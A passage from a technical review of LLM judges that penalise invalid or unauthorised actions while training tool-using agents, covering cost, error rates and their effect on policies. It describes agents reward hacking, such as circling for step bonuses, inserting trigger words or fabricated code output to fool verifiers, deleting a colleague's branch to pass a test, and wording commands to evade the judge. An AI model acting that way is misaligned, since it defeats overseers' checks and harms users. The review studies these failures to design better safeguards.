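In *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) include a language-model judge in AgentTune, mainly for evaluating agents outside the training loop. They justify this design by arguing that calling a hosted model for every attempt during GRPO adds a long delay for a small improvement in the signal, but they give no measurement to support this. For use during training, they provide a distilled judge, a compact text classifier that reads the prompt and the agent's output.

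Distillation trains a small model to reproduce a larger one's verdicts. The small model is fast, but like any trained classifier it needs new labels and retraining whenever a norm changes. The agent's behaviour also changes as it trains, so the classifier increasingly has to judge actions unlike those it learned from. A designer could reduce this problem by periodically having the large model label a fresh sample of the agent's actions.

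AgentTune also has safeguards for designers who do put the large model in the loop. One is to pick the judge's prompt at random for each call, so that the agent cannot adapt to the quirks of a single wording. But some wordings will be stricter than others, so two attempts with the same action may get different verdicts, and GRPO will treat that difference as information about the agent.

Another safeguard is a rule that overrides the judge. For example, one rule caps the judge's score at 0.2 if an answer shares no words with the documents the agent retrieved. A coding agent could have a similar rule that flags any deletion of a protected branch, regardless of the judge's verdict. These rules only catch bad answers or actions that the judge missed. To prevent false alarms, the designer would need another rule that clears actions known to be harmless, such as running the test.

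AgentTune can penalise invalid actions without the language-model judge. In its basic tool environment, a call to an unknown tool or one that raises an exception returns an error message and a step reward of −1.

### Writing the rule once

A language model can write a reward rule before training, which a program then applies with almost no computation, instead of judging every action itself. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5 in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. In the task DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The model wrote a Python function that gave extra rewards along the way, such as a bonus for picking up the key. The function mostly gave bonuses, but a rule for penalties could go wrong in the same ways.

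The agent succeeded in 2.3% of episodes with no extra reward. With a function written in one attempt, average success was 58.3%, but the standard deviation across ten runs was 47.3 points, so some functions worked well and others hardly at all. Wang and colleagues then added a diagnostic step: they trained the agent briefly, checked its results for signs of known faults, and had the model use the findings to revise the function, up to three times. Average success rose to 97.6%, with a standard deviation of 3 points.

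Of 49 reward functions that went through revision and were labelled by their main fault, 23 gave a reward at every step that outweighed the reward for finishing. One function gave 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent collected it by walking in circles, succeeding only about 5% of the time. In another 17, the model got the environment wrong, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for actions.

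Further comparisons show what made the revisions work:

| Information given for the revision | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Training results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Training results and a general list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Training results, the list, and the fault detected in this run | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The general list clearly helped in KeyCorridor, a harder task in which the agent searches along a corridor. The further gain from naming the detected fault is uncertain, because the confidence intervals for both tasks include zero. The automatic checks also made mistakes. In a smaller test with three runs per setting, switching off the check for exploited rewards raised success in KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. Wang and colleagues think the check had prompted unnecessary revisions.

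A written rule needs only one to four model calls in up to 4,500 training episodes, and the designer can read and test it before training starts. But any mistake in the rule is repeated consistently, and an agent has thousands of episodes to exploit it. A model that judges each action can account for unforeseen circumstances, though its errors are harder to find in advance.

A written rule also cannot be used to interpret a new request, such as one to delete a colleague's branch. One compromise is to call the model once per task and have it turn the request into a list of permitted files and operations. A program can then check every action in every attempt against the list. This would work for the branch deletion, but the list might omit the correct repair in src/money.py, because the model would have written the list before anyone had seen the error message.

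### What judging costs

Judging every action takes a large number of calls. Suppose training consists of 200 updates, each with 16 tasks, 8 attempts per task and 30 actions per attempt:

200 × 16 × 8 × 30 = 768,000 actions

If rules run first, they can flag malformed calls and pass routine actions such as reading ordinary source files. A cache can then reuse the verdict when the same action recurs in the same situation. If rules settle 60% of the actions and the cache covers a quarter of the rest, the number of calls falls by 70%:

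768,000 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 230,400 calls

Both percentages are assumptions, and the second may be optimistic. A cached verdict is safe to reuse only if nothing that could affect it has changed. A cache that matched only the command could reuse a verdict on a branch deletion that was reached before the user gave permission. AgentTune matches the task, the whole attempt and the judging criteria, which is safe but saves a call only when an entire attempt recurs exactly. If the judge assesses single actions, the cache could instead match the request, the relevant files and any permissions.

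The cost of judging depends on the length of the prompts as much as on their number. A judge that runs after every action processes the history again each time, while one that runs at the end processes it once. The table assumes that the instructions take 1,000 tokens, that each step adds 500 to the history, and that input tokens have an illustrative price of $1 per million. It ignores the cost of the replies.

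| Method | Calls | Input tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge every action | 768,000 | 6.7 billion | $6,720 |
| Judge every action, with rules and cache | 230,400 | 2.0 billion | $2,016 |
| Judge each attempt once and score every step | 25,600 | 0.4 billion | $410 |

The second row assumes that the remaining calls are of average length. Many model servers can cache the computation for the shared beginning of successive prompts, which would narrow the gap between the first and last rows. Scoring every step in one call still takes much less compute, but the model then has to make thirty judgements at once and may make them less reliably.

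The judge's delay can be a bigger problem than its price. The judge can process many actions in parallel, but the trainer cannot compute a group's advantages until the last verdict arrives.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of using a language model to penalise individual invalid or inappropriate actions. Such an experiment would train the same agent with and without the penalty and keep everything else fixed. Existing comparisons either test something broader or use a different kind of judge.

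Long and colleagues come closest to measuring what a penalty for invalid or inappropriate actions contributes. They report that both of their judge's questions and the penalty for repeated calls contribute to the result, but a repeated search is neither invalid nor inappropriate. Their trained model averaged 70.3% over seven benchmarks, against 68.3% for the best competing agent. The two agents differ in more than the judge, so that gap does not measure the value of the penalty. The main ablations in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* change how the agent uses its memory and leave the evaluator unchanged.

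In *Zero-Shot LLMs in Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Nazir and Banerjee (2025) compared a language model's feedback with human-style feedback generated by simple rules in a simulated driving task. The average reward per episode was 28.5 with unbiased feedback and 7.0 with overcautious feedback, while the language model's feedback did about as well as the unbiased feedback. The experiment shows how much a consistently overcautious judge can reduce reward, but it varied the source of the feedback and did not isolate the effect of penalties for bad actions.

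The evidence is clearer for rule-based penalties. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) penalises an agent for making more than one and a half times as many tool calls as a reference solution. Removing this penalty lowered the combined score on three benchmarks by about 9 points. However, a program can count calls without error, so this result doesn't show how much of the benefit would remain with a judge that makes mistakes.

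## How accurate are the judges?

A judge can be right about 95% of actions and still give most of its penalties to acceptable ones. Suppose that early in training an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 2% are invalid, and that the judge has a detection rate d of 95% and a false-alarm rate f of 5%. Later, training has cut the share of invalid actions to 0.2%:

| Per 10,000 actions | Early | Later |
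|---|---|---|
| Invalid actions | 200 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 190 | 19 |
| False alarms | 490 | 499 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 28% | 3.7% |
| Accuracy of this judge | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy of a judge that never flags | 98% | 99.8% |

The judge has not changed, but over 96% of its penalties now fall on acceptable actions. This is because the invalid actions it used to catch have almost disappeared, while the number of false alarms is almost the same. By accuracy alone, a judge that never flags anything would score better at both stages.

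With b for the share of actions that are unacceptable,

share of flags that are correct = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

For at least half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate f must be no higher than bd/(1 − b), where b is the base rate of bad actions and d is the detection rate. That limit is about 0.19% in the later stage. Anthropic's run-time classifier has an f of 0.4%, so only 29% of its flags would be correct in that stage.

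False alarms also add up over an attempt. If f is 5%, an agent that takes 30 acceptable actions receives 1.5 mistaken penalties on average. If the errors are independent, 79% of such attempts contain at least one mistaken penalty.

A designer therefore needs both error rates, measured on single actions. Most published checks instead report how often a judge agrees with people about whole attempts.

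### Agreement about unauthorised actions

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) comes closest to testing a judge of inappropriate actions. Zhang, Li and colleagues ran four models in three kinds of agent software on 286 tasks. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent posts the user's code in a reply there. Each task comes with a list of actions that exceed the user's authorisation. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, reads the record of the run and decides whether the agent took any of the listed actions.

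To check the judge, one person labelled 100 runs without seeing its verdicts. The person's labels matched the judge's on all 100 runs for task completion and on 97 for unauthorised actions. With a sample of that size, the true rate of agreement on unauthorised actions could plausibly be between about 92% and 99%.

Zhang and colleagues do not say how many of the three disagreements were misses and how many were false alarms, so the 97% does not show which kind of error the judge tends to make. The one they describe was a miss by the human's standard. The agent had to send a booking agent the dates of some performances, but it also sent the venues, cities and ticket tiers. The human thought this went beyond the request. The judge let it pass because the listed violation was sending the full export, which included private recordings and guest lists.

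The other two disagreements make a large difference to a penalty. Suppose that 19 of the 100 runs contained a violation, close to the 19.2% that the judge found in the whole benchmark, and that the same error rates applied to single actions:

| | Three misses | One miss, two false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 84% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 2.5% |
| Correct flags, if 2% of actions are unacceptable | 100% | 44% |
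| Correct flags, if 0.2% are unacceptable | 100% | 7% |

The same 97% could come from a judge whose flags are all correct or from one whose flags are mostly wrong. Even if a judge raised no false alarms on 81 acceptable runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.7%, because the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3/n when there are no false alarms in n acceptable cases. To show that f is below 0.2%, a designer would need about 1,500 acceptable actions without a false alarm.

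The judge also had an easier job than a training judge would. It had a list of forbidden actions for each task, so it only had to decide whether one of them had occurred. A judge that must work out the limits of the user's request could make mistakes that this check cannot reveal. The judge in this check also saw the whole run before deciding, unlike a judge that penalises single actions.

### Agreement about success

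Judges of phone and web agents show similar rates of agreement with people, mostly on whether the agent completed its task. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents that must respect a user's preferences, the judge agreed with people on 97.0% of task-level labels in 100 runs. In *PersonaTrail* (2026), which tests web agents in a similar way, three of the researchers labelled 100 cases for each of three questions. The judge agreed with them on 97% of labels for task success, 95% for following the user's intent, and 88% for respecting the user's preferences.

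For each question, *PersonaTrail* sampled 50 cases that the judge had passed and 50 that it had failed. Labelling a sample of flagged actions directly estimates the share of flags that are correct, which is useful when designing a penalty. A designer could repeat this during training to see whether that share is falling. But the overall agreement measured on a balanced sample does not apply to training, where unacceptable actions are rare.

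Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A judge that never flags anything gets a κ of 0, however high its accuracy. But κ also depends on the base rate of invalid actions. If the judge in the opening example stayed 95% accurate, its κ would be 0.90 if half the actions were invalid, 0.41 if 2% were, and 0.07 if 0.2% were. The κ of 0.94 in *iPrefBench* is therefore weak evidence of how well the same judge would do on rare violations.

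A judge checked on one agent may also be less accurate on others. In *iOSWorld* (2026), another benchmark for phone agents, the judge's κ was at least 0.64 with each of four annotators on runs by Claude Opus 4.6. It was 0.49 on runs by Gemini 3 Flash and 0.60 on runs by GPT-5.4 Mini. Each of those figures comes from only 32 runs, so the drop could be chance. A real drop would matter in training, where the agent keeps changing. Replacing the judge with a larger model did not improve agreement, and one replacement, GPT-5.4, systematically rejected successful runs. A penalty based on such a judge would produce many false alarms.

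The human labels contain errors too. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students labelled 931 runs as successes or failures, with two to four of them on each run. Any two agreed on 88.4% of labels on average. If each of them erred independently at the same rate e, then

1 − 2e(1 − e) = 0.884

and e is about 6%. A perfect judge would agree with any one of these annotators only 94% of the time. A judge's apparent errors may therefore be the annotator's, especially in a check that uses one person per run.

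*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use tools and images, has a stronger design. Three experts independently labelled all 100 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. They had exactly the same information as the judge, so the comparison tests its reasoning separately from any lack of information. However, it cannot detect mistakes that the experts and the judge all make because the record lacks a fact, such as who owns a deleted branch. When a judge is used to penalise agents, at least some of the labels should come from people who know all the facts.

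Few of these checks cover harm. In *AgentRewardBench* (2025), experts recorded whether each web agent's run succeeded, had side effects or repeated actions in a loop, but the benchmark ranks judges mainly by how well they agree with the experts about success. A high rank does not show that a judge would notice an agent deleting a colleague's branch in a run that passed the test.

### Verdicts on single steps

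Judges do much worse on some questions about individual steps. For *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected over 67,000 human labels on the steps of agents operating a desktop computer. They divided each of 305 tasks into subgoals, about nine per task. For each step, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. A subgoal is infeasible if, for example, it requires a menu option that does not exist.

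A language model then answered the same questions after reading the whole run. The scores below are macro-F1, which weights the rare and common answers equally. The last column compares the labels two people gave the steps independently.

| Question about a step | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is it for? | 97.0 | 97.7 | 98.4 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 58.9 | 91.6 |
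| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 52.8 | 94.1 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 93.3 | 97.6 |

At maximum reasoning effort, Sol and Luna were almost as good as a person at judging whether something had been done, but not at judging whether it could be done. Sol cost about $250 for the whole set and Luna about $15. Luna was nearly as good as Sol on completion but much worse on progress, a trade-off that matters to a designer who has to pay for hundreds of thousands of verdicts.

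People called the subgoal infeasible in 15.3% of steps, and Sol did so in 5.1%. Together with the score of 61.9, these shares imply approximate error rates. Let x be the percentage of steps that both call infeasible. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "infeasible" and "feasible", so

0.619 = x / (5.1 + 15.3) + (79.6 + x) / (94.9 + 84.7)

and x is about 3.2. If the published shares and scores cover the same steps, Sol detected only about 21% of the infeasible cases and raised false alarms on about 2% of the feasible ones. Its accuracy was about 86%, barely above the 84.7% that it would have achieved by calling everything feasible.

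Without explicit reasoning, Sol called 9.7% of steps infeasible and scored 67.5. The same calculation gives a detection rate of about 35% and a false-alarm rate of about 5%. More reasoning made the judge more lenient, so it raised fewer false alarms but missed more infeasible steps. But reasoning raised the score on completion from 67.8 to 94.3, so a designer who chose the reasoning effort by that score would get a judge that misses more infeasible steps.

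Wang and colleagues suspect that feasibility is more subjective, since an option may seem not to exist until someone opens the right submenu. Whether a subgoal is feasible is also a broader question than whether a particular click or command will run. But two people agreed with each other far more than either model agreed with people, so subjectivity can explain only part of the gap.

### Can language models check preconditions?

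Planning puzzles offer a cleaner test of whether a model can recognise an invalid action. They describe a state as a set of facts s, and an action a is applicable, or valid, if its preconditions pre(a) are all among them:

pre(a) ⊆ s

For example, a package can be loaded into a truck only if both are in the same place. A program can check this exactly, so the test does not depend on human labels.

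Early results were poor. In *ACPBench* (2024), several small models correctly answered between 48% and 68% of yes/no questions about applicability, where guessing would give about 50%. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) replaced the yes/no questions with open ones, such as listing every applicable action. A list with even one extra or missing action scores zero.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave both kinds of question to newer open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters. On average, the models did far better when they only had to assess a given answer:

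| What the question tests | Open question | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions are applicable now | 15.5% | 81.7% |
| Whether and where a plan fails | 45.5% | 71.3% |
| Whether an action can ever become applicable | 2.9% | 62.5% |

The yes/no column is closer to the work of a penalty judge, which assesses one action at a time. The open question about applicability is closer to building a mask, which requires a complete list of applicable actions. Part of the difference in accuracy comes from the scoring. If each verdict were right 82% of the time and errors were independent, nine verdicts in a row would all be right only 17% of the time.

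A judge with 82% accuracy would still be a poor basis for a penalty. If it erred equally often on valid and invalid actions, and 2% of an agent's actions were invalid, only about 8% of the actions it flagged would be invalid.

Larger models that could reason before answering did much better at finding the first inapplicable step in a plan. With reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B found it in 93.1% of plans. In 2025, Kokel and colleagues had reported 78% for o1-mini, an early reasoning model. This task resembles judging actions in sequence, since a model fails if it misses the faulty step or flags a valid step before it. It is easier in one respect, because the model can assume that every plan contains a fault. The same model listed all the applicable actions correctly in only 39.2% of cases. Huang and colleagues did not test the largest commercial models, which may do better at both tasks.

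Extra information can lower a model's accuracy. Huang and colleagues asked two models which facts could ever become true, and gave them the results of a search through the possible states. Complete results raised accuracy by 13 to 15 percentage points, but partial results made it lower than it was with no results. False results lowered it by 23 points in one model and 29 in the other. *GroundAct* (2025), which tests whether agents can infer from their surroundings what they can do, also found that more information about the environment sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. A designer who shows the judge an excerpt of the state should therefore check that the excerpt improves its verdicts.

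A model's internal activations may also indicate validity more accurately than its stated verdict. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of Qwen3.5 models to predict whether a proposed answer was valid. It was right 66% of the time on average, compared with 50% for the models' own verdicts. A designer with access to a judge's activations could try the same method, although 66% accuracy is far too low for applying a penalty.

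These errors matter mainly in environments such as WebShop, which give no clear sign that an action has failed.

### What a perfect judge would add

A judge's accuracy does not show how much its errors affect the agent. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021) measured this effect by training the same agent with a fallible judge and with a perfect one. The fallible judge was a trained classifier, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about today's prompted models.

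The agents played 25 text adventure games. At each step, a small language model generated possible commands, and the agent estimated the value of each and chose one with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. The classifier was RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, which the researchers had fine-tuned on short descriptions of moral and immoral behaviour. Its input was only the word "I" followed by the command, with no description of the scene. The perfect judge, or oracle, used the moral annotations in the games' source code.

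*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* compares two ways of applying a verdict. One subtracts 0.5 from the reward after a flagged action, which is an action penalty as defined earlier. The other subtracts 10 from the action's estimated value before the agent chooses. That makes a flagged action about 22,000 times less likely relative to the alternatives, so it works almost like a mask. Immorality adds up the severity, from 1 to 3, of each action that harms others in an episode, and progress is the percentage of the remaining game score that the agent earned:

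| Judge and method | Immorality | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Classifier, 0.5 off the reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Oracle, 0.5 off the reward | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Classifier, 10 off the value | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Oracle, 10 off the value | 0.13 | 3.52% |

With the near-mask, the classifier cut immorality by 39% and the oracle cut it by 96%. The paper's text gives 64% for the classifier, but its table does not support that figure. The classifier's errors therefore prevented more than half of the possible improvement. With the reward penalty, the classifier achieved about half of the oracle's reduction.

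The averages hide large differences between games. The near-mask with the classifier reduced immorality in 22 of the 25 games, but Starcross and Moonmist account for half of the average reduction. In Zork I, immorality fell only from 4.84 to 4.32 with the classifier, but to 0.06 with the oracle.

The researchers set the classifier's threshold so that it would flag 10% of the acceptable actions in a test set. The classifier still barely affected the agents' progress, but this is weak evidence that false alarms are harmless. The agents earned less than 4% of the available score even without a judge, so they didn't get far enough into the games to show how much they would lose if the judge forbade an action they needed later.

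Higher overall accuracy did not mean better detection of the worst actions. The researchers also tried a classifier that estimated how pleasant a situation was. Given a random immoral action and a random acceptable one, it ranked the immoral one as worse 59.4% of the time, against 72.5% for the morality classifier. Yet the agent that used it did less of the most serious harm, such as killing a person (a score of 0.040 against 0.054). Such actions were rare, and the difference could be chance, but a designer should measure detection separately for the violations that matter most.

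Using the morality classifier's probability without a threshold gave worse results. Subtracting ten times the probability from each action's value left immorality at 2.42 and reduced progress to 3.08%. A graded penalty also applies to harmless actions, as the previous section explained.

At about the same time, Nahian and colleagues tested agents with a "normative prior" in three text worlds. According to *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, those worlds had only 12 locations and no objects to interact with, so agents had far fewer chances to cause harm or be wrongly flagged.

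Even with a better judge, the agents trained with the reward penalty would still have behaved immorally at times. With the oracle, their immorality score was 1.26, about ten times the score with the near-mask. The games sometimes reward immoral actions, which made up 17.2% of the actions that earned points in the experts' walkthroughs, so a deduction of 0.5 may be too small.

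## What do wrong verdicts do to the policy?

The average penalty for an action is λ times the rate at which the judge flags it. If those rates differ between actions in ways the designer did not intend, the agent still learns from the differences. Some judges make errors that no choice of λ can offset.

### The range of workable penalty weights

Consider two tasks for the coding agent. In the first, it has to fix the failing test, and deleting the colleague's branch raises its chance of passing from 0.6 to 0.9. Let Δ be this gain of 0.3, d the rate at which the judge flags the deletion, and f′ the rate at which it flags the permitted route. The permitted route pays better if

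0.6 − λf′ > 0.9 − λd

which rearranges to

λ > Δ / (d − f′)

With d = 0.9 and f′ = 0.05, the penalty weight must exceed 0.3/0.85, or about 0.35.

In the second task, the user asks the agent to delete branches that have already been merged. Doing so earns g = 0.2 more than idling, which the judge never flags. But the judge often mistakes these deletions for unauthorised ones and flags them at rate f. The agent gains by doing the work only if g − λf is above 0, so

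λ < g / f

With f = 0.7, the weight must be below about 0.29. Training uses one weight for both tasks, and no number is above 0.35 and below 0.29. The table shows the most profitable behaviour at three weights:

| λ | Colleague's branch | Merged branches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Deletes it | Deletes them, as asked |
| 0.3 | Deletes it | Ignores the request |
| 0.4 | Leaves it alone | Ignores the request |

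At 0.3, a compromise between the two limits, the agent gets both tasks wrong.

A workable weight exists only if the lower limit is below the upper one:

f < g(d − f′) / Δ

In this example, the judge must flag fewer than 57% of the authorised deletions. Better detection would not be enough, because even with d = 1 and f′ = 0 the weight would have to exceed 0.30, which is too high for the second task. If f fell to 0.1, any weight between 0.35 and 2 would work.

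Real training covers many tasks, so the weight must exceed the largest lower limit and stay below the smallest upper limit. If one task has no clean solution and its shortcut always works, then Δ is 1 and the weight must exceed about 1.18. The policy then keeps a useful action worth 0.2 only if the judge flags it less than 17% of the time.

### How false alarms add up

When an attempt has many actions, the expected number of flags replaces the flag rate. Suppose the agent takes 30 acceptable actions to fix a test and succeeds 60% of the time, while giving up at once earns nothing and incurs no flags. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the agent incurs 1.5 mistaken penalties on average, so attempting the fix is worthwhile only if λ is below 0.6/1.5 = 0.4. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the limit on λ would be 5.

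False alarms also make shortcuts more attractive, because a shortcut often takes fewer steps. If it replaces m acceptable actions, the agent avoids mf expected flags, and the weight that deters it becomes

λ > Δ / (d − mf)

If the judge catches the shortcut 90% of the time (d = 0.9) and wrongly flags 5% of valid steps (f = 0.05), deterring a shortcut that saves 10 steps takes a penalty weight above 0.75, but the agent gives up at 0.4. If the shortcut saves 18 steps, the expected penalty is the same with or without it, so no weight deters it. If it saves more than 18, a heavier penalty makes the shortcut more attractive.

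### Random errors and errors tied to one kind of action

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of verification error. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the output is right, while the chance of a systematic error also depends on other features of the question or output, such as its format or a particular word.

If a judge's errors are random, it flags every acceptable action at the same rate. Two acceptable ways of doing a task then incur the same expected penalty if they take the same number of actions, so false alarms give the agent no reason to prefer either. The penalty discouraged the authorised deletions because the judge flagged them 70% of the time and never flagged idling. Random errors would penalise deletion more than idling only if idling took fewer actions.

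Random errors still add noise to the reward. With λ = 0.4 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the penalties on 30 acceptable actions have a standard deviation of

0.4 × √(30 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.48

When the agent passes a task half the time, the outcome has a standard deviation of 0.5. False alarms therefore nearly double the variance of the reward, so the trainer needs nearly twice as many attempts to estimate an advantage with the same precision.

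More attempts do not help with systematic errors, because they further train the agent to avoid the authorised deletions. The agent may also become less likely to take similar actions that the judge would accept, because the same parameters affect both.

Such errors can also disappear from the training records without anyone correcting them. Suppose 10% of the agent's acceptable actions are authorised branch deletions, and the judge wrongly flags 70% of these and 1% of the rest. The overall false-alarm rate is 7.9%. Once the agent stops deleting branches, the rate falls to 1%, and the judge appears to have improved. To notice the change, a designer would have to test the judge on a fixed set of labelled actions as well as on the agent's current ones.

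### Learning and collapse under random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model what random errors do when the verdict is the whole reward. They study verifiers, which accept or reject a model's answers to mathematics or coding problems. A verifier's "positive" is an acceptance, while a penalty judge's positive is a flag, so the terms need translating:

| Event | Verifier's term | Penalty judge's term | Rate |
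|---|---|---|---|
| Bad output passes | False positive | Miss | 1 − d |
| Good output does not pass | False negative | False alarm | f |
| Good output passes | True positive | Correct pass | 1 − f |

The model depends on Youden's index J, which is the verifier's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. In a penalty judge's terms,

J = (1 − f) − (1 − d) = d − f

For a given prompt, let p be the probability that the policy produces a bad output. The reward is 1 if the output passes and 0 if it does not, so the average reward is

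q = 1 − f − Jp

and its standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by σ, the expected advantages are

good output: Jp / σ

bad output: −J(1 − p) / σ

The gap between them is J/σ. With one good output, one bad output and a step size of η, p then changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. If J is positive, p falls towards 0 and the policy learns. If J is zero, p has no tendency to move. If J is negative, p rises towards 1, and training makes the policy worse until it collapses.

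The last factor also makes bad behaviour slow to disappear once it is rare. With d = 0.9 and f = 0.05, p falls about 80 times more slowly when p = 0.02 than when p = 0.5.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Python programming problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO for 1,410 steps and randomly changed the verdicts of a test suite. The model initially solved about 12.8% of validation problems. Each row averages five runs, with the error rates translated into a judge's terms:

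| J | Detection rate d | False-alarm rate f | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.16% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 20.8% |

The results support the predicted boundary at J = 0 more strongly than the title's claim that errors change the rate of learning but not the final result. In theory, every run with a positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy, but these runs stopped at accuracies between 14.6% and 20.8%, and Rad and colleagues say they cannot tell where the runs would have ended. The claim fails even in theory if training includes a KL penalty, a common term that pulls the policy back towards the original model. Some bad behaviour then remains permanently, and a smaller J leaves more of it.

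### When false alarms cost more than misses

The two runs at J = 0.3 suggest that misses are worse than false alarms, and Rad and colleagues warn that a verifier's false positives, which correspond to a penalty judge's misses, are especially dangerous. That warning may not hold for a penalty judge, because about 87% of the model's early answers in their experiment were wrong. At that error rate, their formula gives a gap J/σ of 1.55 for the judge with only false alarms and 0.68 for the one with only misses, which is consistent with the two runs.

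Unacceptable actions are usually much rarer. If they make up 2% of all actions, the same formula gives 0.66 for the judge with only false alarms and 3.9 for the one with only misses. The order reverses, and false alarms now slow learning about six times as much as misses do. This happens because a judge without false alarms flags very little, so σ is small and dividing by it makes each flag count for more. Without the division, the gap is J in both cases. Nobody appears to have tested this reversal.

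### What the model assumes

The model treats a whole output as a single choice, assumes large groups and small update steps, and leaves out any reward apart from the verdict. But an action penalty is added to a task reward. If a shortcut raises that reward by Δ, the agent learns to avoid it only if λJ exceeds Δ, which is the earlier condition for deterrence with f′ equal to f. A positive J is therefore necessary for deterrence but not sufficient.

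The experiment also held the error rates constant. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites one verifier whose detection rate fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model that wrote the answers became stronger. That verifier had no reference answers and was tested outside reinforcement learning. A similar fall during training could turn a positive J negative.

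The assumption that matters most for a penalty judge is that every bad output is equally likely to pass. Suppose 95% of the agent's unacceptable actions are malformed calls, which the judge flags 98% of the time. The other 5% are deletions of colleagues' branches, which it flags 2% of the time because the commands look routine. If it also flags 5% of acceptable actions, then

average d = 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02 ≈ 0.93

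average J = 0.93 − 0.05 = 0.88

J for deletions = 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03

The judge is less likely to penalise a deletion than an ordinary acceptable action, although it looks excellent on average. Once training has removed the malformed calls, the penalty gives the policy a slight incentive to choose deletions over acceptable actions, even if deleting a branch doesn't help with the task.

The average J gives little warning, because it turns negative only when deletions make up about 97% of the remaining unacceptable actions. Their share grows as the malformed calls disappear, which lowers the average detection rate. A designer should therefore calculate d − f separately for each kind of violation, using as f the false-alarm rate for whatever the agent would do instead.

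### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues tested systematic verifier errors on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, each time using a verifier with one deliberate error that was otherwise correct.

Rejecting correct answers written in a common format only delayed learning. The models stopped using the format and eventually reached about the same accuracy as with a correct verifier. Accepting wrong answers did more damage. When the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right one, nearly all wrong answers passed by about step 50, so rewards no longer differed and accuracy stopped improving.

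In two other tests, the verifier accepted any output that contained a particular word. According to Gupta and Joshi's figures, accuracy reached 85.6% with a correct verifier, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python". With "Certainly", the model added the word to mostly sound arithmetic. With "python", it wrote code that was never run and made up the output. The two verifier errors were equally simple, but accuracy fell further with "python" because the rewarded habit replaced correct arithmetic.

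The error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes, and collapse could occur even when it was very low. In another comparison, accepting wrong answers on only one side of the correct value led to collapse, while accepting them on both sides led only to a plateau, despite the higher error rate.

Gupta and Joshi find that, across the studies they review, random errors mostly slow learning, while wrong acceptances that the policy can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems when the verdicts on 40% of the questions were reversed. It reached 75.9% with correct verdicts. One exception is Llama-3.1-8B, which collapsed when 30% of verdicts were reversed, although J was still 0.4.

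For a penalty judge, the dangerous error is a miss that the agent can produce at will. If the judge misses an unauthorised deletion at random half the time, the deletion still incurs an average penalty of 0.5λ, so a larger weight λ can deter it. But if the judge always misses the deletion when the agent words the command in a certain way, the agent can use that wording to avoid the penalty, however large λ is.

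These results are less reassuring about false alarms when applied to a judge of agent actions. The models could give up the rejected format because another format conveyed the same answer. When another verifier rejected every correct answer in English, models learned to answer in Chinese. Similarly, if the judge penalises one way of writing a command, the agent can write it another way to the same effect. But if the judge flags every edit to a file the user did not name, and the repair requires such an edit, the agent cannot make the repair without being flagged. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy plateaued when wrong rejections covered a whole domain.

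All this evidence comes from studies of verifiers that check final answers and programs, mostly with Qwen models. Gupta and Joshi found no study that trained an agent with an imperfect judge of its actions, so the lessons for action penalties are inferences.

### Correcting for known error rates

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, use estimated error rates to correct the training signal. Their "backward" correction replaces each verdict with a number that is right on average. For a penalty judge, the equivalent is

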